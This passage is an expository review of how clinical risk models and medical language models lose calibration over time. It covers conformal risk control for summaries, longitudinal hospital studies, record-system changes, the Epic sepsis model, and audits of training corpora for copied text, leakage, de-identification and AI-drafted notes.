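Conformal risk control doesn't need confidence scores to be calibrated. It uses them only to decide which outputs a person should check. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, apply it to medical summaries. To catch sentences that the patient's record doesn't support, the method works as follows:

1. Choose an error limit, for example that at most 15% of summaries may contain an unsupported sentence without a flag.
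2. Collect summaries from the hospital and label every sentence as supported or unsupported.
3. Score each sentence for how well the record supports it, and try different thresholds, flagging every sentence at or below the threshold.
4. Count the summaries in which at least one unsupported sentence escapes. Choose the lowest threshold for which (failures + 1) / (summaries + 1) is at most 15%.

With 99 labelled summaries, the threshold may allow at most 14 failures, meaning summaries that contain an unflagged error. The calculation also counts the next summary as a failure, because its result is unknown, which makes 15 failures in 100 summaries, or 15%. If the next summary comes from the same population as the labelled ones, its chance of containing an unflagged error is at most 15%, averaged over possible sets of labelled summaries. There is no guarantee if it comes from a different population.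 Even when the guarantee holds, the limit is an average over all patients, so the error rate can be higher for a particular group.

The scores can be coarse. CARE prompts GPT-5-mini five times to rate a sentence's support as full, partial or none, and averages the answers, so the scores move in steps of 0.1, as with GPT-4o's ten samples. A worse scorer leads to more flagged sentences. On summaries of doctor-patient conversations, GPT-5-mini kept within the limit by flagging 14% of sentences, while Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that a hospital can run on its own computers, had to flag all of them. This is a problem for organisations that can't send private records to an outside company.

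CARE also looks for omissions by showing the clinician any sentences from the record that seem both important and missing from the summary. It limits the average share of true omissions that it fails to show. Because a sentence has to pass two thresholds, one for importance and one for being missing, Bedi and colleagues test pairs of thresholds in a fixed order and stop at the first pair that fails. The limit holds with 95% confidence and needs at least 19 labelled documents. When they set the importance threshold alone and added the other afterwards, the error rate rose to between 19% and 50%.

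The method was tested on five collections, including private discharge summaries, with Llama-3.3-70B writing the summaries. With a limit of 15%, average error rates ranged from 5.7% to 12.8% for unsupported sentences and from 2.0% to 10.4% for omissions. For the private discharge summaries, the clinician would still have to read 236 of about 359 sentences in the record.

The limit also depends on who labels the errors. GPT-5 provided the labels, and two clinicians checked a small sample. On 15 of the conversations, the omission rate was 3.3% by GPT-5's labels, 6.7% by one clinician's and 21.0% by the other's. Neither clinician checked the private discharge summaries.

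### Moving the thresholds to other records

The team then applied the omission thresholds from each collection, unchanged, to the other four. The table gives the average percentage of omissions missed, with the source of the thresholds on the left.

| Thresholds from | Conversations | Hospital stays | Chest X-rays | Private discharges | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
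| Hospital stays | 7.9 | 10.3 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Chest X-rays | 10.4 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 11.1 |
| Private discharges | 9.5 | 15.5 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| Articles | 8.3 | 11.6 | 0.4 | 7.1 | 7.4 |

In 19 of the 20 transfers, the rate stayed within 15%. In the other, which applied thresholds from private discharges to hospital stays, it reached 15.5%. The rate for hospital stays was 10.3% with their own thresholds, so the transfer led to about 50% more missed omissions. The formal guarantee applied to none of the transfers. The rate usually stayed within 15% mainly because the 95% confidence requirement gave the thresholds a wide margin to start with, but errors still increased within that margin.

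The controls for unsupported sentences tolerate less drift. When the team set the threshold on the shorter private discharge records and tested it on the longer ones, the error rate was 17.5%, compared with 12.7% for a random split. Longer documents create more chances to miss an unsupported sentence. If the control has a 10% chance of missing each one, it fails on 10% of summaries with one such sentence and 27% of those with three. The error rate could also rise at a single hospital if its records grew longer over the years.

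Transfers between collections are only a proxy for the passage of time. Going from conversations to X-ray reports changes the type of document, the writers and the patients together, which may be a bigger change than a hospital sees in several years. But time also brings changes that none of these transfers contain. A new drug might enter every kind of record, and the scoring model might not recognise it. A new guideline might make a detail important that clinicians used to leave out, so that the old labels no longer define the right errors. Drift over time could therefore do more damage than the transfer results show.

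The main CARE results can't show drift either, because the team split the documents at random. A direct test would set the thresholds on one year's documents, apply them to each later year, and have clinicians label a sample from every year.

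## Follow-up of clinical risk models over months and years

Researchers have followed conventional clinical risk models for up to a decade. These models compute a probability from a fixed list of facts, such as age, diagnoses and blood results. In most follow-up studies that measured both calibration and ranking, calibration got worse, but the models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before. Most of this evidence comes from stored records, with much less from systems in daily use.

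### Veterans' hospitals

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, used 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to build seven models to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can develop in hospital. Their methods included logistic regression, neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The team then tested the unchanged models on admissions from each of the next nine years. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018), in *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, did the same for death within 30 days, starting with admissions from 2006.

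| | Acute kidney injury | Death within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Test years | 2004–2012 | 2007–2013 |
| Discrimination | Stable | Stable |
| Least calibration drift | Random forest, neural network | Neural network, then random forest and L2-penalised regression |
| What the drift coincided with | Fewer injuries, changed links between predictors and outcome | Changed mix of patients |

For kidney injury, the AUROC stayed at roughly 75%, but all seven models began to overestimate risk. The overestimate kept growing for the regressions and stayed small for the machine-learning models. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that the share of admissions with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the same years. If only prevalence had changed, the odds formula would give k = 0.79, and a prediction of 10% should have become 8.1%. But patients also got older, and more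 had a history of cancer or diabetes. A model that treats these as risk factors would have predicted higher risk while injuries became rarer, so its error would exceed what the formula implies.

The same review describes a clearer case of this in heart surgery. EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after an operation, overestimated deaths among 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011:

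| | Average prediction | Observed deaths | Predicted deaths for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 5.6% | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| End of the period | 7.6% | 2.8% | 2.7 |

Prevalence shift can't explain these figures, because it would have lowered the average prediction, but the average rose by two points. Either surgeons were operating on sicker patients or staff were recording risk factors more thoroughly. Either way, patients with a given score had become less likely to die.

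Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), compared the weaknesses of different methods for predicting mortality and kidney outcomes in veterans. In the mortality models, a changing mix of patients harmed the random forest, the neural network and the L2-penalised logistic regression, which penalises large coefficients, less than the other methods. In the kidney models, the methods' performance diverged when the links between predictors and outcome changed.

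Covariate shift theory suggests why a changing mix of patients might hurt ordinary regression most. A logistic regression without interaction terms adds up a separate contribution from each predictor. If diabetes matters less in very old patients than in younger ones, the sum will be too high for some patients and too low for others, and those errors cancel only while the mix stays the same. Random forests and neural networks can learn that one predictor's effect depends on another. But L2-penalised regression adds up its predictors in the same way as ordinary regression and drifted about as little as the random forest, so this can't be the whole explanation.

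The causes are also less certain than the table suggests. The mortality paper links drift to the mix of patients, not the death rate, whereas the thesis reports that overprediction grew in all the models as event rates fell. The two findings may concern different features of the calibration curve. Both are associations over seven or nine years in which patients, practice and outcomes changed together, and with so few data points, it is hard to separate the causes.

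A domain language model may drift more than the networks in these studies, even though it is also a neural network. Those networks learned from a year of admissions nationwide, while a single hospital may have few labelled cases of a rare outcome. Researchers at Stanford compared a large pretrained network with a logistic regression over time and found that neither was consistently better calibrated.

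### Two German hospitals through Covid-19

The models in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* are closer to domain language models. They are transformers, and their inputs include diagnosis codes derived from admission letters and nursing notes. A small language model called TinyBERT picks out disorders and findings from the text, and a second model converts these to codes.

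The team, mostly staff of Dedalus HealthCare, trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at a community hospital and at a heart and diabetes centre. They tested the community hospital's models on data from 2018 to 2021 and the heart centre's on data from 2019 to 2021. The AUROCs ranged from about 90% to 98%, and the team found no significant difference between any two years, including the pandemic years.

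Calibration was less steady. At the community hospital, the calibration curves for delirium and sepsis moved away from the diagonal at higher predicted risks, and the sepsis curve shifted slightly at the heart centre. The kidney models showed no such shift. The expected calibration error did not clearly rise from year to year for any condition, so the results are stronger evidence of miscalibration in later years than of a steady worsening.

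The team suspects that the shift for delirium and sepsis comes from how hospitals record these outcomes. A patient counted as having either condition if the discharge record contained the diagnosis code, and coding habits change. For kidney injury, the team applied a standard definition based on laboratory values. Sample size was another possible cause, since delirium and sepsis are much rarer than kidney injury. The team tested this by cutting down the kidney data and then artificially lowering the injury rate, but neither step produced a shift.

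The recorded rates fit the coding explanation. At the community hospital, delirium rose from 1.92% of cases in 2019 to 3.17% in 2020, which multiplies the odds by 1.67, then fell to 2.63%. Real illness can vary that much in a pandemic, so the figures aren't conclusive. The change was larger at the heart centre, where recorded delirium rose during a campaign to recognise and treat it better. The researchers discarded that hospital's cases from before 2017 to avoid mislabelled patients. This was sensible for building a model, but it removed the period in which an older model would have been least accurate.

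The community hospital's sepsis model also raised more alerts over time, flagging 11.86% of cases in 2018 and 17.17% in 2021, although the recorded rate of sepsis barely changed (1.67% and 1.66%). Even if the model caught every case, only 14% of its alerts were right in 2018 and less than 10% in 2021. The team links the increase in alerts to longer patient records, which contain more observations. Records also grew longer at the heart centre, but the share of patients flagged there stayed near 13%.

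The paper nevertheless concludes that the models remained as useful as before. It bases this on net benefit, which combines true positives (TP) and false positives (FP) among N patients at a threshold t:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) · t / (1 − t)

The sepsis threshold was 2.67%, so a false alarm counts for only 1/36 as much as a true one. If all 5.3 extra alerts per 100 patients were false, they would count as much as missing 0.15 of the 1.66 sepsis cases among those patients. A loss of that size is easy to miss in a significance test, but it could still matter to nurses who answer the alerts. The paper mentions a different sepsis model that the hospital switched off after its alerts more than doubled during the pandemic.

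### The change of record system in 2008

Covid-19 changed the patients, but a change of software was enough to ruin some models at Beth Israel hospital in Boston, the source of the MIMIC data. In 2008, its intensive care units replaced the CareVue record system with MetaVision, which gave every measurement a new code. The code for heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045.

The public data have shuffled dates, but Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained the true years under a restricted agreement. From the first 24 hours of 21,877 intensive-care stays, they predicted whether the patient would die in intensive care. They trained one set of models on 181 separately coded measurements. For a second set, clinical experts had grouped the codes into 68 concepts, so that both heart-rate codes counted as heart rate and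 three kinds of glucose test counted as glucose. The team retrained each model every year on all earlier data and recorded the largest fall in AUROC from the first test year, 2003:

| Model | Separate codes | Grouped codes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 13 points | 1 point |
| Random forest | 29 points | 6 points |
| LSTM (a recurrent neural network) | 22 points | 13 points |
| GRU-D (a recurrent network built for missing data) | 18 points | 7 points |

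With separate codes, the models lost accuracy abruptly at the changeover. Yearly retraining did not prevent this, because records from before the changeover contained no examples of the new codes. Most models did not recover quickly afterwards. GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new data.

A random split does not reveal the problem because it puts records from both systems in the training set. The random forest scored 82% on a random split but averaged 76% when tested on each following year. With grouped codes, it scored 86% on the random split and averaged 85% on the following years.

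Nestor and colleagues measured only how well the models ranked patients, so we can't tell which way the predicted probabilities moved in 2008. A model that had lost its inputs might have predicted the average risk and stayed calibrated, or it might have treated a missing heart rate as informative and given everyone the wrong risk.

Later work on the same hospital can't easily fill this gap. The newer public version, MIMIC-IV, gives each record's date to within three years, but Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) note in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* that it leaves out material from CareVue. They also found that none of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning in health had tested a model over time. Their framework trains a model at each point in time and tests it on data from all later points, but it too scores models by AUROC.

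### Four systems in daily use

Stored records can be more complete than the data a live system receives, because a blood result still pending at prediction time may have been added later. In *Validation is not enough*, Georgy Kopanitsa followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months each, using the inputs available at the time of each prediction. Nobody retrained the systems or changed their thresholds during that time.

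Each cell below gives the value at validation, then in the first six months of use, then afterwards.

| System | Slope | Intercept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 | 82%, 81%, 78% |
| B: sepsis | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 | 80%, 79%, 75% |
| C: diagnosis in specialist clinics | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 | 84%, 83%, 82% |
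| D: adverse outcome within 30 days, from scans | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 | 86%, 83%, 79% |

In Systems A and B, the slope had clearly fallen within six months, while the AUROC was still within a point of its original value.

Part of that early fall may come from the move from a validation dataset to live use rather than from drift, because the move changes how complete the inputs are from the first day. Across the four systems, Kopanitsa found that the slope dropped by an average of 0.08 in the first three months and 0.11 over six months. The later change, from 0.88 to 0.71 in System A, is better evidence of drift because both figures come from live use.

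The direction of the error is harder to determine from the table, because the paper does not state whether the intercept comes from a joint fit or from a fit with the slope fixed at 1. In System A's later phase, the two possibilities lead to opposite conclusions. Under a joint fit, a patient with a score of 5% had a risk of 7.9%, and a patient with a score of 50% had a risk of 41%. Scores below about 22% would be too low, and most patients probably had scores in that range, since only about 9% of predictions preceded a transfer. With the slope fixed at 1, an intercept of −0.36 means that the true odds were on average 0.70 times what the scores implied, so the system overestimated risk overall. A hospital would need to know which fit was used before adjusting the scores.

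System D is the exception to the pattern. Its AUROC fell by seven points, the most of the four, but its slope fell the least in the later phase, from 0.95 to 0.89. This is odd, because a loss of ranking accuracy usually lowers the slope too. When scores separate patients less well but remain as spread out as before, they are too extreme. If the log-odds scores follow bell curves of equal width among patients with and without the outcome,

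slope = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / spread

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and the spread is the standard deviation within each group. With an unchanged spread, System D's slope should have dropped to about 0.77, and System A's to 0.85 instead of 0.71. By this rough calculation, D's scores must have moved closer together and A's further apart.

System D works from measurements that software extracts from scans, and some extractions were incomplete. If the system fills the gaps with typical values, patients' scores become more alike, which lowers ranking accuracy but keeps the scores from being too extreme. Kopanitsa doesn't report how the system handled the gaps, so this is only a possible explanation.

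### Missing inputs and their limits as an explanation

Kopanitsa also examined which changes accompanied the falling slopes. He measured input missingness, the share of expected input fields unavailable at prediction time, and data latency, the delay before data reached the system. The figures below are standardised regression coefficients. A value of −0.42 means that the slope was 0.42 standard deviations lower when the indicator was one standard deviation higher.

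| Indicator | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Data latency | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in available features | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Outcome prevalence | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

In every system, the loss was more closely associated with missing inputs and delays than with demographics. In A and B, the growing gaps were mostly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and forms staff had not yet completed. This agrees with the lesson from Boston that a model can fail because of how data arrive, even if the patients stay the same.

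But these associations may not be causal. Missing inputs increased and slopes fell over the same months, and any two steady trends will correlate even if neither causes the other. The main pooled analysis included a term for time, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

The coefficients are also puzzlingly precise. With about two dozen monthly values, a coefficient near zero would normally have a 95% interval of about ±0.4, unless the regression explained nearly all of the variation, but the intervals for demographics are about ±0.08. The paper reports that its main trends are based on monthly values but doesn't explain how the regressions reached such precision.

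The slopes may instead have fallen because staff acted on the scores. Systems A and B, whose slopes fell most, are the ones that put patients on an escalation list or trigger alerts. If staff prevented some of the predicted outcomes among high-scoring patients, as in the home-visit example, the slope would fall even with perfect data. The study did not model this effect.

Kopanitsa is the work's only author and studied a single organisation. He anonymised the systems, so outsiders can't check the results against another hospital that uses the same product. He also excluded systems whose owners often retrained them or changed their thresholds, so the sample can't show how common drift is among systems that hospitals actively maintain. He describes the work as a conceptual and methodological contribution, not a definitive evaluation of these systems. It is still unusual in reporting slopes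 and intercepts for several unchanged models in live use. Calibration worsened first in A and B, which is consistent with the veterans' studies.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Discussions of drift often cite Epic Systems' sepsis model, the best-known disappointment among clinical models in use, but it is mostly evidence about something other than drift. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUROCs between 76% and 83%. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three outside evaluations and got 65%. In one of these, which covered nine hospitals, AUROCs ranged from 54% to 72%.

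Like other external tests, these evaluations can't show drift, because the patients, the treatment habits and sometimes the definition of sepsis differed from those at Epic's development sites from the start. The model could have performed just as badly on its first day. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes the model's coefficients as static, so the differences in performance between hospitals come from the hospitals and the testing methods, not from different versions of the formula.

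The evaluations at the University of Michigan come closest to a follow-up at one site. Two earlier ones found AUROCs of 63% and 62%. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the same model on more recent patients at Michigan and three other health systems. The Michigan data ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The lowest AUROC at any of the four was 65%. The small rise means little because the studies included patients differently, but there is no sign that the model's ranking of patients, which was poor from the first Michigan test onward, got worse.

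Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 82% to 92%, but scores were still not comparable between health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set its threshold at 14 on the model's 0 to 100 scale, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025. The four health systems in the study kept computing the original version's scores in the background after they switched to the second. If they continued, they could measure drift in an unchanged model without its alerts influencing care.

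### From risk models to language models

The changes that made these models less accurate would also affect a language model. If care improves, a model that learned from the old outcomes will overestimate risk, whether it reads a patient's conditions in a table or in a note. A note might mention the better care, but a model trained before that care existed has seen no outcomes that show its effect. Changes in how hospitals code outcomes matter just as much. They could shift the calibration of Lang1's comorbidity predictions, as they may have done for predictions of delirium and sepsis in Germany.

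A language model that reads notes should handle a change like the one in Boston better, because "heart rate 92" looks the same in a note before and after the software assigns a new code. Nestor's team tried something similar by automatically grouping the codes according to their written descriptions. This partly restored the performance of logistic regression and GRU-D, but not of the random forest or the LSTM. Models pretrained on coded records, like those at Stanford, have less protection because a new code is a word that was not in their training data.

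The comparison does not hold for missing inputs. System A takes a fixed set of fields, so software can count the empty ones, but a discharge note has no such list. If a blood result is late, the doctor may write "culture pending", leave the test out or copy yesterday's value, and the model will produce a probability in each case.

A hospital could instead count the diagnoses that a program like the German team's finds in each note. But a fall in that number might mean that patients were healthier, doctors were writing less, or doctors had started using abbreviations the program doesn't recognise.

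## Audits of the training corpus

The people who assemble a training corpus decide which notes and years to include and what to remove. A model learns the record-keeping habits in those notes, and its probabilities can become miscalibrated when the habits change. An audit can find many of these habits without waiting for a later year's outcomes. But the largest audits measured the text of notes, not its effect on a model, so their implications for calibration are mostly inferred.

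### Copied text

Doctors often begin a note by copying the previous one and editing it. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined 104 million notes from Penn Medicine, a hospital system in Philadelphia, and found that 50.1% of the text consisted of runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record.

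The figure depends heavily on the definition. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) compared each outpatient note at Oregon Health & Science University with the same author's previous note on that patient. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) studied an intensive care unit at the same university, using the record software's log of what doctors typed, pasted or inserted from a template.

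| Records | What counts as copied | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Medicine | Ten-word runs from the patient's earlier text | 33.0% (2015) | 54.2% (2020) |
| Oregon, outpatients | Words matching the last note by the same author | 47.9% (2009) | 58.8% (2018) |
| Oregon, intensive care, junior doctors | Text the doctor pasted | 42% (2017) | 56% (2022) |

Copying rose in all three, but the rise measured at Penn is probably overstated. The collection starts in January 2015, so the first notes had hardly any earlier text to match. Penn also changed its inpatient record software after 2017. In the Oregon intensive care unit, senior doctors pasted no more in 2022 than in 2017, so the trend in a corpus also depends on whose notes it includes.

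Copied text can be out of date. Grattan and colleagues checked the pasted text in 173 junior doctors' notes against test results, drug records and orders, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. Most of the 521 errors were omissions, but 58 were statements that were no longer true. One note still listed a heart drug as being stopped after staff had restarted it. Outdated statements were more common in notes with more pasted text, though the correlation was weak (0.22) and one reviewer did all the checking.

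This could make a model overestimate risk. Suppose it has learned that patients whose notes mention oxygen have a 30% risk of readmission. Some years later, a quarter of these mentions are leftovers from earlier notes, and the patients concerned have a risk of only 10%. The risk that goes with the word is now

0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10% = 25%

and the model still gives 30%.

Repetition also changes how much each patient counts in training. Suppose a hospital trains a readmission model on every daily note. It has 900 patients who stay 3 days and 100 who stay 15 days, and 9% of the first group and 30% of the second return. The readmission rate is 11% counted by patient but 16.5% counted by note, because the long stays supply 1,500 of the 4,200 notes. A model that can't tell the two groups apart will predict a 16.5% readmission risk for every patient.

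*Redundancy-Aware Topic Modeling for Patient Record Notes* describes a case of such overweighting. A standard topic model linked breast cancer and glaucoma, which are unrelated, because a few patients with very many notes had both. The best remedy accounted for the copying without discarding any text.

Removing repeated text seems to have little effect on accuracy. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, built a program that looks up which templates and earlier notes each note drew on. It deletes templated passages of at least 50 characters and keeps only the first copy of pasted ones. The program removed 47.3% of the text in the charts of 1,000 Stanford patients. In tests on several patient groups, F1 for predicting outcomes such as readmission within 30 days changed by between −0.011 and +0.018.

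Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, studied a corpus of facts that a language model had extracted from 167,034 published case descriptions, rather than from hospital notes. They found that 79.4% of the corpus was redundant. A model trained on the corpus without duplicates recognised diseases better than one trained on the same amount of text from the original corpus.

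Both results concern accuracy, so they don't show whether a model trained on cleaned notes also stays calibrated for longer. Its calibration should suffer less when a template changes, but the cleaning can introduce a new break in the data. Cahoon and colleagues' program uses hospital logs, or counts repeated passages if there are none. If the logs begin halfway through a corpus, the program will clean the older notes differently from the newer ones.

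### Templates, codes and the choice of years

In 2018, templates supplied 55.9% of the text in the Oregon outpatient notes, and doctors typed 29.4%. An edit to one widely used template can therefore change a large part of the corpus in a day. Staff turnover also changes the notes. Rule and colleagues found that clinicians' notes were 1.8% longer for each year later that they had joined. At that rate, a clinician who joined in 2018 would write notes about 26% longer than those a similar colleague who joined in 2005 wrote in the same year.

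A change of coding system affects the recorded outcomes as well as the inputs. US hospitals moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes in October 2015, so a corpus covering 2010 to 2020 contains outcomes recorded under two sets of rules. Suppose a complication was recorded in 8% of stays under the old codes and 12% under the new ones, though the patients were no different. If half of the training records come from each period, a model that can't distinguish the two periods from the notes will learn the average of 10% and underestimate the outcome from its first day in use. Its predicted odds would be too low by a factor of 1.23, according to the odds formula for prevalence shift.

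A hospital can avoid this by training only on outcomes recorded under the new codes, or by defining the outcome without codes, as the German hospitals did for kidney injury. Translating old codes into new ones helps less, because it can't recover diagnoses that doctors did not record under the old rules.

The choice of note types determines how much of this change a model is exposed to. Steinkamp and colleagues found that nurses' care plans and doctors' progress notes consisted mostly of duplicate text, while notes on operations and phone calls contained much less. Phone notes averaged 42 new words, compared with 798 in the history a doctor takes when a patient is admitted to hospital. *Building Patient Journeys in Hebrew* (2025) describes a Hebrew model whose developers aimed for a wide range of topics and medical practices, and tried to limit duplicates from clinics where staff copy the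 previous visit's record.

The text in a corpus can also change because the way it is collected changes. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, studied three large collections of web pages that developers use for pretraining. All three changed most sharply in 2017, when the organisation that gathers the pages widened its search. The number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two.

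Hospitals in Tanzania had a similar problem while moving from paper to electronic records. According to *Challenges of data quality for the management of prostate cancer in Tanzania*, staff entered many notes in both systems, and 1,097 of 2,600 notes (42%) were duplicates. Someone who looked only at the text could mistake the resulting jump in the number of notes for a change in the patients.

### Notes that reveal the outcome

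A doctor who plans to send a patient home tomorrow may say so in today's note. A model that predicts discharge can then score well by finding that sentence, although its prediction only repeats what the staff have already decided. This is a form of leakage, in which the input contains the answer.

Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, tried to remove it from a model that predicts whether patients will go home the day after planned spine surgery. They had already excluded notes written too close to discharge, but the model still relied on discharge-related words. They removed these words in three steps:

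1. Train a clinical version of BERT on the notes as written.
2. Use SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the words of the input, to find the words with the most influence. Select those in the top 1% that also appear on a list of discharge terms.
3. Replace the selected words with a blank marker and train again.

A second model combined note text with coded facts about the patient and the operation. A separate set of rules masked terms in its notes such as "dispo" (short for disposition, or where the patient goes next) and "within 24 hours".

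| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes only, as written | 88% | 0.09 | 68% |
| Notes only, masked | 85% | 0.07 | 57% |
| Notes and coded facts, before the SHAP step | 92% | 0.09 | 82% |
| Notes and coded facts, after it | 91% | 0.02 | 0% |

Cho and colleagues conclude that masking made the probabilities more cautious and better calibrated. This is plausible for the notes-only model. Worse ranking usually raises the Brier score, so if the score fell on the same patients, calibration probably improved. The paper doesn't report a calibration intercept or slope, which would show whether it did.

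The combined model's apparent improvement after the SHAP step is not evidence of better calibration. Before that step, 70 of the 313 patients in the validation set (22%) went home the next day. Afterwards, the model predicted that nobody would and was right for 96% of patients, which implies a rate of only 4%. Masking words can't change how many patients went home, so the two results must come from different patients or different labels. Predicting the average rate for every patient would score 0.17 when the rate is 22% and 0.04 when it is 4%. Both versions of the model score about half of that, so the change in the rate accounts for nearly all of the fall from 0.09 to 0.02.

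The same discrepancy makes the loss of recall hard to interpret. The masked model never gave a probability above 0.5, the threshold for predicting discharge, but it still ranked patients well. A lower threshold would have restored some of the recall.

Some leakage may also remain. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the researchers used only notes from the day of the operation. For the others, they used notes up to two days before discharge. A patient who left on day five could therefore have notes from day three, and a note that mentions the third day after surgery shows that the patient didn't leave on the first. Using only notes from the day of surgery for everyone would prevent this.

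Leakage matters for drift because it makes a model's predictions depend on how clinicians write their notes. If a new template adds the heading "Disposition" to every note, the word stops distinguishing patients who are about to leave. Testing on later records won't reveal this risk while notes are still written the same way. Readmission models can have a similar weakness, since notes often mention planned returns. NYUTron's high scores for such patients could fall if doctors started recording those plans somewhere else.

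### De-identification and dates

Before researchers can share notes, they usually have to remove details that identify patients, including dates. A common method shifts all of one patient's dates by the same random amount. A readmission 12 days after discharge keeps that interval, but a patient treated in 2012 can appear to have been treated after one treated in 2019.

Without the records' real dates, auditors cannot build a temporal test set. They also cannot trace the causes of drift, because they cannot see when a template appeared, when copying increased or which codes were in force. The public Boston records have this limitation.

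Hospitals can often keep the year in de-identified records, because one of the two de-identification methods that US privacy rules accept allows it. The year is enough for most of the tests in earlier sections. Thomas and colleagues advise developers to preserve timestamps, and had to leave out one web collection because it had no date field.

De-identification can also make the training text differ from the text a model processes in use. If a blank marker replaces every name in the training notes, the ordinary notes the model later processes will contain words that were absent from its training. The developers of the Hebrew model replaced identifying details with generic names and terms so that the text still reads naturally. An update to the de-identification software can have the same effect as a new template, so the audit record should include the software version.

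### Notes drafted by AI

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cites a study of five US institutions in which 1,809 of 8,581 clinicians had adopted one. A change this widespread could affect notes as much as a new record system would.

The effect of AI scribes on note length differs between studies. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, notes were 690 characters shorter with a scribe, after adjustment for the patients' age and condition. Notes without a scribe averaged about 11,000 characters. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a review of six earlier studies, reports that notes grew in some cases, by 30 to 50 words or by 542 characters. The products and the notes they replaced differ, so a hospital can't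 assume that a scribe will make its notes shorter or longer.

*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* tracked doctors' edits to 248 of an AI scribe's drafts, which contained 44,589 words. The doctors deleted 2,274 words and added 18,140, so about 95% of the scribe's words went into the record. The wording of these notes therefore depends partly on the vendor, and an update to the scribe could change it for all users at once.

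Scribes also change what the notes contain. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, clinicians said that the notes held details they would not have recorded themselves. If scribes routinely record a fact that doctors used to record only when it worried them, as in the "lives alone" example, that fact would become a weaker sign of risk. Scribes can also omit details, invent them or attribute a statement to the wrong person, so the error could go in either direction.

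None of these studies was designed to test a risk model on notes from before and after the change. A hospital could do this while only some of its doctors use a scribe by comparing the fixed-slope intercept for both groups of notes over the same months. Patients and treatments would change for both groups, so a gap that opened only after the scribes arrived would suggest that the notes were the cause. With 1,000 discharges in each group, only a difference of about a third or more in the odds could be distinguished from chance. The hospital would also need the intercepts from before the change, because doctors who volunteer for a scribe may see different patients.

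In an analysis published in October 2026, Thomas and colleagues used software to estimate how likely texts in two of the web collections were to be AI-written. The estimate was flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and then rose sharply. The frequency of phrases typical of language models, such as "rich tapestry", followed the same pattern.

The detector's estimates for web pages may not hold for the clinical shorthand in hospital notes, which different people write with different tools and for a different purpose. If a hospital's software logs which notes began as AI drafts, the hospital doesn't need a detector, because the log would give the exact share of AI-drafted notes for each month and ward.

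### An audit record

Laitinen Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency-First Medical Language Models*, propose a standard set of documents called TeMLM. It has a datasheet for the corpus, a card for the model, and a log of every step from extraction to release. These are the parts most useful for explaining drift:

| Entry | What to record | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
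| Source | Hospital system, search query, note types | Whether the collection changed or the patients did |
| Dates | Time span of the notes | Which templates, codes and treatments the model learned |
| Exclusions | Filters, removed duplicates, missing data by period | Whether someone removed the very changes a live model will meet |
| Duplicate curve | Overlap between training and test notes | Whether the first test was too easy |
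| Version | A hash of each file, and the code that produced it | What changed between two models |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash proves that the corpus is the one in the log, but not that the description of the corpus is true.

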